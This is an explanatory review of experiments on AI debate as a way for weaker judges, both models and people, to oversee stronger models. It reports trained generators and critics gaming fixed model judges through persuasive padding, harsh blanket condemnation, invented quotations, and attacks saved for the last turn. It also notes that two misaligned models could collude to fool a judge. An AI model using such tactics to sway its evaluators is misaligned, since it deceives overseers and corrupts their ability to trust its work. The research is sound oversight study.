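| Debater and judge | Task | Critic | Judge, solution only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 89.8 | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
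| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 74.1 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 85.6 | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | 73.1 | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | 73.5 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to about 7 points. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the Gemini pairing, for example, the judge accepted a wrong solution on 18.3% of all puzzles after a consultancy and on 8.3% after a debate. It hardly ever rejected a correct solution in either format.

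### Why three pairings gained and two did not

The gap between how well the debater and the judge solve problems alone does not explain why only the Qwen judge gained. The larger Qwen debater solved 73.7% of the programming problems alone, and its judge solved 65.2%. The gap was almost the same for gpt-oss, whose debater solved 67.7% and whose judge solved 59.0%.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead. First, the critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when the judge sees only the solution. In the table, the critic leads by 12 to 20 points in the first three pairings and is level or behind in the other two. Second, the judge must check the critic's argument and not just summarise it.

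One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected s only if s was smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen judge reran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out the correct minimum, and the judge tried its own case with three nodes and a total of 3. It found that the program built a tree with a total of 5.

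The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. The critic pointed out that a program printed 4 for the input 0, when the correct output was 1. The judge wrongly claimed, in a table it drew up, that the program had a special rule for this case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers had a Claude Opus model review the judges' correct verdicts for signs that the judges had done their own checking. In the three pairings that gained, it found signs of this in at least 88% of these verdicts in both full consultancy and full debate. For gpt-oss, the share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for the smaller Qwen pairing it fell from 67% to 53%. No human checked how reliably the Claude model identified independent checking.

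The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. Elasky and colleagues found that when the critic was wrong, the larger Qwen judge's recall (roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly) dropped from 0.875 to 0.466, even though this judge was supposed to be one of the careful ones. Problems that mislead a critic are likely to be harder, which explains some of the drop. Even so, the researchers suspect that judges often accept the critic's opinion without checking it. If so, debate works here mainly by replacing the judge's opinion with a stronger model's.

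The researchers warn that five pairings support a hypothesis but do not establish a general law. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also cannot separate those effects from differences in general ability. The critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

A further test supports the first condition. Elasky and colleagues kept the larger Qwen pairing's transcripts but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written them. They also tried both judges without the instruction to be suspicious of the proposer.

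| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 |

The debate score hardly changes. The gap narrows because the judge gets better at assessing a one-sided case, and in the last row the gap is no longer statistically significant. Half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse in consultancy. The simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, so they were not better for every model.

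### One criticism is enough

Removing the speeches and showing the judge only the solution and the critic's first assessment made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that gained, the judge reached the same verdict with or without the speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. With the Gemini models, the shorter format cost about $0.13 per puzzle instead of $0.49. Adding a second independent consultant did not significantly help the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse, so the benefit did not come simply from more text or computing.

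This agrees with the one-round results of Kenton and colleagues and with the self-play experiment on hidden stories. Replies may still be useful in training, where a debater might avoid a bad argument because it expects a reply.

Later results on mathematics problems show that the choice of baseline still matters. For the gpt-oss pairing, Elasky and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 68.2 with consultancy and 74.6 with debate, but the judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the solution. The consultant's speeches had made the judge too willing to agree, and debate only brought the score back to about the solution-only level. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate improved on the solution alone, scoring 69.0 against 64.1, while consultancy scored 53.5.

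Unreliable answer keys can also distort these comparisons. Elasky and colleagues had earlier used BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and found that debate made the judge accept far more programs labelled wrong. Their automated review of the benchmark then found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a list of dates that included both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that means ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge was marked wrong for accepting them.

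### Is this still debate?

In the comments on Elasky and colleagues' post, Julian Michael, who had led the 2023 NYU experiment, objected that the format was no longer adversarial and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning one model helping another to mark an answer. The critic can agree with the proposer and both can win, whereas in the 2018 proposal one player's win is the other's loss. A critic that is free to agree has no reason to attack a correct solution, so the judge never faces a skilled opponent arguing against the truth. Debate was supposed to withstand such opponents, and Michael thought research on oversight should test it against them.

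He also questioned macro-F1, because it gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject about equally often. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of them but only 0.40 when it accepts 90%. Debate might therefore look better only because it makes the judge accept solutions less often.

Elasky and colleagues conceded this could happen but showed it explained little of their result. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, random guessing at the two judges' acceptance rates would produce a difference of about 1 point, but they observed 14. Ordinary accuracy also rose, by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for Qwen.

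They accepted the first objection and described their format as collaborative. They had chosen it to make the comparison with open consultancy fairer, since neither format forces a model to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. For training, they suggested rewarding one side and penalising the other when the two disagree, doing neither when both give the right answer, and penalising both when they agree on a wrong one. This last rule would discourage a critic from approving everything, but applying it requires knowing which answers are wrong.

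## Training debaters against a model judge that never changes

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic could agree with a solution, and neither model was trained to win. Three teams studied the adversarial version in 2026. They reward the critic whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, and optimise the players hard against a judge whose weights stay fixed. This is close to the 2018 pixel game, in which Irving and colleagues trained the judge in advance and then let the players search for whatever would persuade it. The main difference is that the first player writes its own solution instead of being told which answer to defend, so its accuracy can rise or fall as it gets better at winning.

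### Why the answer matters more than the verdict

After training, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind keep only the model's first response. The critic and the judge are there to provide a training signal, so the score that matters is answer accuracy. The earlier training runs in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* assigned each debater an answer, so they could measure only judge accuracy.

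Arcadia Alignment notes that a judge only needs to be informative on average, like an imperfect reward model in ordinary training. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of a model's solutions are right, and that the judge accepts 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct only 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss. But a right solution still receives three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training pushes the model towards right solutions.

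### Fifty solutions in place of a training run

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment imitated it with best-of-N selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question. The judge, a weaker open model called Qwen3.6-35B, was asked whether the solution was correct and answered yes or no. A solution's score was the judge's probability of "yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities of "yes" and "no".

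Because best-of-n takes its n draws from this fixed pool, with repeats allowed, the experimenters can calculate the result without drawing anything. If N solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), the chance of ending up with the one ranked r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second removes the cases in which every draw ranks below r. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. The experimenters can therefore increase the pressure on one player without changing it for the other.

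With a critic, the calculation runs backwards from the end of the debate. For each solution, the critic's best-of-m favours the critiques that lower the judge's score most, and the average score after those critiques becomes the solution's value. The proposer's best-of-n then favours solutions with higher values. A solution therefore does well only if the judge still scores it highly after the critiques it would actually face. Khan and colleagues had instead scored arguments against a dummy reply.

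On ten competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, moving from best-of-1 to best-of-20 without a critic made the proposer win more often but solve fewer problems. A round of criticism removed this effect, lowering the win rate and raising accuracy. A rebuttal raised accuracy further.

The pattern did not hold on every task. On abstract grid puzzles, selecting against the judge alone already improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a weak judge is not always exploited. On proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, adding a critic helped but adding a rebuttal made results worse. Arcadia Alignment also let a lone proposer think for as much extra text as the longest debate used. Debate still worked better on code and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

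Making the critic stronger added almost nothing to accuracy in any of the three domains. In a follow-up, one of the researchers found that sampling more critiques helps, but mostly because averaging them gives a steadier estimate of a solution's quality. Selecting the most damaging critique made little further difference, except on code with a rebuttal. This result fits poorly with a theory that relies on opponents finding the strongest objection.

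One of the programming problems shows the effect of a stronger critic. The task was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching tree, and the proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the sample in the problem statement. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and concluded that the formula matched each of them, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a strong critique, the critic chose a tree of three points in a row, starting from the middle, and claimed that the answer is 4, while the formula gives 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

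Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail on that tree. But the correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach an end and four more, on average, to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict because of faulty arithmetic. On another problem, even the strongest critique lacked a working counterexample, and strengthening the critic lowered accuracy.

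The main results come from only 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet usually failed them, though 30 questions chosen more broadly gave similar trends. A more basic limit is that selection can only pick from what the model would have written anyway. With training, a model can discover a trick on one question and use it on the next, which selection doesn't allow.

### When winning and being right come apart in training

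The gap between reward and accuracy also appears when a model actually learns from a judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics with a judge that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* had found that a consultant's answers get worse as it searches harder against a frozen judge, while a debater's answers hardly change.

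Another 2026 experiment added a critic to this kind of training. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They worked on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The experimenters compared four ways of rewarding the model:

- for matching the true answer;
- for convincing the judge with no critic present (open consultancy);
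- for convincing the judge after one critique;
- for convincing the judge after a critique, a reply and a closing statement by the critic.

Answer accuracy on new problems rose in all four training setups. Consultancy gave the smallest improvement and training with true answers the largest, with both forms of debate in between. When a copy of Qwen3-30B replaced Llama as the judge, the results of the four setups were hard to tell apart. That judge could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly when training began, so a critic had little to add.

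Meanwhile, in the longer debates, Llama's accuracy as a judge fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms. It also learned to save its attack for the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge's accuracy fell in the same way but more slowly.

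The training algorithm may explain why the proposer kept improving when the judge was likely to reject even its good work. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that earn more than the average of the eight. If the critic lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, the average falls by that amount too, and the algorithm reinforces the same attempts as before. The proposer can therefore keep learning as long as right solutions earn slightly more than wrong ones. If the critic won every time, all eight rewards would be equal and the proposer would stop learning.

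The result comes from a single random seed, and the experimenters had spent more effort improving the debate instructions than the consultancy ones. They also had no version with an untrained critic, so they could not tell whether the critic's training helped. They blamed the exploitation on the rules, under which the critic gains from every rejection, has no reason to be honest and speaks last. As possible remedies, they suggested penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides write closing statements simultaneously.

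### Google DeepMind's generator and critic

Kenton and colleagues ran a larger experiment two years after their study of nine question sets. One model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both the generator and the critic. The generator solved a mathematics problem similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and the critic argued that the solution was wrong. Each role had private reasoning that the other role and the judge could not see.

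The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gives eight independent verdicts on each debate. The generator's reward, r, is the share of verdicts that accept its solution, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts accept the solution, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues don't use the true answers to set these rewards. They use the answers only to measure progress and to train a separate model for comparison, which shows roughly how well the method could do with a perfect judge.

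On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the problems held back for testing. The generator starts slightly below that and soon overtakes the judge, so a weaker model supervises a stronger one for most of the training.

To track whether this supervision is holding up, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Like macro-F1, it guards against a judge that looks accurate only because most solutions are right:

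MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects and FP the number it accepts. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. The following figures show how it reacts when a generator learns to exploit a judge:

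| Invented figures, 70 right and 30 wrong solutions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted (TP) | 60 | 69 |
| Right solutions rejected (FN) | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong solutions rejected (TN) | 20 | 3 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (FP) | 10 | 27 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Although the judge now accepts nine out of ten wrong solutions, its accuracy drops by only eight points, while its MCC falls by more than half. The MCC would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject nearly everything, so it can detect exploitation by either player. Kenton and colleagues call judge exploitation "reward hacking" and define it as a decline in the judge's MCC during training.

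### A slightly higher peak that lasts

| What the model learns from | Training runs | Highest accuracy on new problems | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| The judge, after a critique | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| The true answers | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's peak accuracy was about two points higher, closing 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that this improvement is real but acknowledge that the figure is too high, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

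They consider it more important that the accuracy lasts, which seems right. A developer needs true answers to know when accuracy has peaked and training should stop, and with those answers they wouldn't need a judge. Without them, the developer sees only the reward, which is highest when the debaters are exploiting the judge most.

The two-player game, however, trained more slowly than the one-player runs. To keep it stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the one-player rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Slower learning could by itself delay exploitation, but it does not easily explain the higher peak. Other evidence suggests that the players had not simply run out of training time. When Kenton and colleagues matched generators and critics from slightly different stages of training, later versions beat earlier ones at first, but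 after about 40% of the run neither side was consistently improving.

The same test showed no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

### How a generator exploits a judge and what a critic changes

When trained with only the judge, the generator learned to pad its mathematical solutions with text that served only to influence the verdict. One kind of padding appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The generator also used unproved shortcuts and an authoritative tone. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated the generator's steps.

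One problem in the published transcripts concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss delivers letters 1 to 9 in order, letter 8 is finished before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The generator answered 2⁷ = 128, on the grounds that each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not and that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But letter 9 may have been typed in the morning, or may arrive after some of the others have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all 128 cases gives 704. The judge repeated the generator's assumption about letter 9 as fact and accepted 128.

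A trained critic can interrupt this. On another problem, the generator had to find the smallest value of an expression and mistook a necessary condition for a sufficient one. The critic replied in fewer than 100 words that no permitted numbers could produce the generator's minimum. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against the solution.

The critic also learned to raise weaker objections, such as complaining that the problem was ambiguous about whether the numbers had to be real. These complaints sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. Early in training the critic often admitted that a solution was right, but later it hardly ever did. Kenton and colleagues had instructed some critics to be impartial and confirm correct solutions, and others to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, the two groups behaved alike because the reward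 for winning had overridden the instructions.

Skill at exploiting a judge also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from true answers overfitted, doing better on the problems it had seen and worse on new ones. This gap was much smaller for a model that learned from the judge. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from question to question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable problems in a large training set might be enough to teach a model a habit that it applies everywhere.

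### Word limits as a handicap

These results depended on a restriction on the critic. In preliminary runs without it, the critic's criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Answer accuracy then collapsed, probably partly because a generator that always loses gets the same reward for good and bad solutions.

Kenton and colleagues therefore told the critic to keep within 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess, but did not limit the private reasoning. All three limits produced similar training curves. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debates, but the generator's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

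The critic needs such a handicap because it can read the solution before choosing its attack, while the generator has to write something that will withstand any attack. Some imbalance is welcome because it forces the generator to be convincing from the start. With a 100-word limit, however, the critic may not be able to explain a subtle error. The limit also has to suit the judge and task, and the experimenters could tell that theirs worked because they had the true answers. Without an answer key, a developer would find it harder to know whether the critic was winning because the solutions were bad or because the limit was too generous.

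Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, as long as the generator's first answer comes out right. They want the critic to act like a "highly motivated defense attorney", who makes the best possible case whether or not the client is guilty. They were less happy with the transcripts, where the critic often used emphasis and exaggeration instead of argument. Another concern is that a single model plays both roles, so the model that a developer would deploy as an honest problem solver has also practised misleading a judge. The experiments did not test whether that affects its behaviour on other tasks.

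### Weaker judges and players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a handicapped judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to keep its response under 50 words. It had to depend on the debate because it could hardly have solved the problems itself. The judge's MCC held up worst without a critic, better with a critique and best when the generator could also reply to the critique. Answer accuracy followed the same order. When the generator could reply, training against the handicapped judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training against the normal judge with only a critique. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

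This is one of the few results in which a reply clearly helps, and it fits the idea that debate helps a judge more when the judge can do less by itself. The transcripts are less encouraging, because the critic mostly invented quotations from the solution or errors in it when facing the handicapped judge, and the judge often accepted them. The generator's replies then copied the critic's emphatic style, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw the reply. A tool that checked quotations against the solution, like those in the experiments on hidden stories, would have caught some of the fabrications.

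In another test, the generator was instructed to produce a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Its accuracy began far lower than usual but recovered to about the same peak. Deceiving the judge on purpose is harder than solving the problem, so the generator learned during training to ignore the instruction. With the handicapped judge, this took about 20% of the run. Accuracy also recovered without a critic, so the recovery came from the reward rather than from debate. Debate again helped the judge resist exploitation for longer.

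Kenton and colleagues then gave both players misleading instructions and used the handicapped judge. The generator still reached roughly its normal peak, but the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge performed worse. They call this a mild test, since a model given a bad instruction is easier to correct than one that has learned a dishonest aim. They add in their blog post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try to win, so two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

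### A critic that recognises the truth but cannot get it across

The critic's reward levelled off early, and Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability. They froze the generator and trained the critic with true answers in two ways. When the critic acted as the judge and earned reward for classifying solutions correctly, it learned the task well. When it earned reward for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, whether that meant defending or attacking the solution, it improved only slowly.

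So the model can learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but has trouble conveying the difference to the judge. The judge's verdicts may be too erratic to learn from, or the judge may change its initial verdict too rarely. Elasky and colleagues also found that a good critic helps little if the judge does not examine the criticism. In both cases, a more capable critic would not solve the problem.

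The scoring rule may add to the difficulty, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is sound. If the critic exposes a faulty step, the answer could still be right by luck, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. Narrowing a debate to one small point therefore helps much less.

### Why the two training studies sound so different

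Kenton and colleagues present debate as a way to reduce judge exploitation, while the Qwen experiment is best known for a critic that made it worse. Their set-ups differ in several respects:

| | Qwen experiment | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Largely solved before training | Plenty of room for improvement |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Limit on the critic's text | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
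| Accuracy without a critic | Kept rising | Rose, then fell |
| Judge during debate training | Rejected more and more right solutions | Stayed reliable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the difficulty of the problems. If a model solves, say, 95% of them, a critic that attacks only wrong solutions can win at most 5% of its debates. Nearly all the remaining reward comes from getting correct solutions rejected. On harder problems, the critic can earn more reward by finding real mistakes. The word limit probably matters at least as much, since their own critic dominated the game when it could write without a limit.

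The two studies also differ in which player's exploitation of the judge stood out. In the DeepMind runs, the generator exploited the judge when it had no opponent, and adding a critic stopped this. In the Qwen runs, accuracy without a critic never collapsed, perhaps because the runs lasted only around 100 steps. Since the critic had no collapse to prevent, its own exploitation of the judge was more noticeable. Both studies found that answers improved more with a critic than without one, and that an unrestricted critic learns to exploit the judge. No experiment has changed the problems, the judge and the word limit one at a time, so it is unclear which of them accounts for the difference.

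The results conflict more sharply on whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment found a fixed critic about as good as an optimised one. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, fixed critics did no better than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. As with a fixed judge, a generator could learn to get past a fixed critic over a long training run, but might not when its answer is only selected from 50 solutions. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may start to matter only once the proposer has begun to exploit the weaker one.

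Training both players can also achieve nothing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained both the prover and the estimator in prover-estimator debate, using small Llama models. The estimator's probabilities stayed erratic, and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. The models often could not break a claim into relevant parts, so the experiment is better evidence about the ability that debate training requires than about whether honesty wins once the players have it.

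## Whether results with model judges hold for human judges

In the training experiments, debaters learned to persuade a fixed model, but the proposal calls for human judges. An argument that persuades a model might fail to persuade a person, or it might mislead both. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) tested this with what is essentially a text version of the pixel game.

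The experiments used two sets of reading exams for Chinese students of English. RACE has written passages and four options per question, and DREAM has dialogues and three options. Each option gets its own agent, which picks a sentence from the passage. A fixed question-answering model, the judge, sees that sentence instead of the passage, and the agent tries to make the judge's probability for its option as high as possible. Like the pixel players, the agents can choose evidence but can't invent it. Some agents try every sentence on the judge before choosing. Others are networks trained to predict a sentence's effect on the judge, and they choose without running it.

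The main judges were two sizes of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Their answers were easy to sway. For one dialogue about life 50 years from now, each of the three agents found a sentence that made the larger BERT give that agent's answer a probability above 99%.

### Sentences chosen for a model and shown to people

Perez and colleagues then showed single sentences to people who had not read the passage. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the agent's answer on 100 RACE questions.

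| How the sentence was chosen | Agent's answer is right | Agent's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5 | 15.8 |
| Search against the smaller BERT | 68.4 | 28.4 |
| Network predicting the smaller BERT | 74.6 | 31.1 |
| Selection by people | 75.1 | 30.4 |

Sentences picked to convince a model persuaded people about as well as sentences picked by other people. This was also true for wrong answers, where the best agent nearly doubled the share of people it persuaded. That share rose by 22 percentage points for right answers and by 15 for wrong ones.

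Searching directly against the judge worked best on the judge but less well on people. Perez and colleagues suggest that search sometimes finds a sentence that sways the judge because of a quirk in the judge, while a network that only predicts the judge has trouble learning such quirks. If so, some of the gains from optimising harder against a model don't carry over to people. The difference was under four points overall and did not appear on DREAM, which has far less training data.

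A model judge's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much the sentences chosen to convince it would help people. When people saw the sentences from all the competing agents together, they answered 73.2% of RACE questions correctly with the best selection method, reading 3.3 sentences on average instead of 18.2. They scored 82.3% with the whole passage and 52.5% with no text. The best method chose sentences to convince a crude judge that only measures how similar the words in two texts are. Judges of this kind answered fewer than a third of RACE questions correctly by themselves, while the larger BERT answered 69.4%. Yet people scored slightly lower, 72.4%, with sentences chosen to convince the larger BERT. On DREAM, people also did better with sentences chosen for the smaller BERT (83.8%) than for the larger one (75.0%).

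The opposition between agents may not have mattered much either. Picking the sentences most similar to the question, with no agents defending answers, gave 69.7% on RACE and 79.1% on DREAM.

Competition helped a model judge with harder material than it had trained on. A judge trained on short passages scored 44.1% on long ones when it read them in full, 44.7% when it read random sentences from them, and up to 50.2% when it read sentences chosen by competing agents. This modestly supports training a judge on questions with known answers and then using it on harder ones.

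### The same debates in front of people and models

These agents could select evidence but not argue. Carro and colleagues had both people and models judge written debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies and didn't have experts check them. One true statement was that the United States constrained an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement paired with it was that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flight wasn't viable. This fits a broader false belief that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

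Each debate had three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Every human participant saw one debate or one consultancy and chose between the two statements once before it and once after. The p-values below are adjusted for multiple comparisons.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
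| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, the only model tested with consultancy, fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

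The human debate group started below 50% accuracy, which makes its improvement look larger, because people who guessed again would drift back towards 50%. But guessing can't explain why people who started with the wrong answer switched more often than people who started with the right one. Based on the percentages, 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer switched, compared with 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer. In consultancy, 16 of 39 switched to the right answer and 18 of 41 switched away from it, as one would expect if people mostly followed the consultant.

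Two more groups read a debate alone before discussing it with others. One group's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other's from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change was statistically significant. Across all 324 people who judged the statements they had just seen debated, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point rise is probably a better estimate of the benefit than sixteen points. The final scores of the original debate and consultancy groups differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with so few people.

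Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a related but different statement after the debate. For example, someone who had read about the supersonic ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly better than chance. The researchers take the similar final scores of the two debate groups as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the uncertainty range for the difference between the groups is −15 to +13 points, so the result is also compatible with no carry-over.

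### How much of the contrast comes from the starting point

The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker models, which do not. But the people began near chance, while most of the larger models began at 85% or above. GPT-5.2 gained 5.5 points, which removed 37% of its errors, and the human debate group gained 16 points, which removed 28% of theirs. By this measure, debate helped GPT-5.2 at least as much as it helped people.

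High starting accuracy can limit how much a judge improves, but it can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though that drop was not quite significant. Nor does it explain the results of the three small models, which had plenty of room to improve. Much of the small models' difficulty came from the order of the arguments. Llama scored 83.3% when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second, so debate helped it in one order and badly misled it in the other. Gemma scored 67.7% and 27.3% in the same two orders. A developer can detect this flaw by swapping the arguments, and it is weak evidence about whether the model can follow a debate.

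To start the models nearer to 50%, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a general belief about the technology, which was true half the time and false half the time. Two of the five larger models then improved significantly, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Those gains are close to the pooled gain for human judges. The other three models changed by less than two points. The next table covers only judges with a false general belief, which the human judges actually held and the models were assigned.

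| Judge with a false general belief | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (45) | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

People improved most, but with only 45 of them the change was not significant. GPT-5.2 gained from debate when it had no assigned belief and became more wrong when it was assigned a false one, possibly because of its instructions. These told it to respond authentically from the assigned perspective and disregard its general knowledge, but also allowed it to change its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. A model that keeps closely to its assigned perspective will seem unwilling to change its answer, so the test partly measures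 how a model plays a role, not just how it revises a belief.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title suggests. Debate helped people, and it helped some models when they had enough to learn from it. It failed with other models for reasons, such as sensitivity to order, that may have no close human equivalent.

### Panels of judges

A panel can be more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

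0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

If all three members always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Voting also lowers accuracy when the members are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three by combining the answers of people who had read the same debate but never met. Majority accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant. Confidence was a useful weight because people were right more often when they were more confident. In a pooled sample, verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of verdicts reached that level.

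After people discussed the debate in small groups, their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before, 62.2% after), but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

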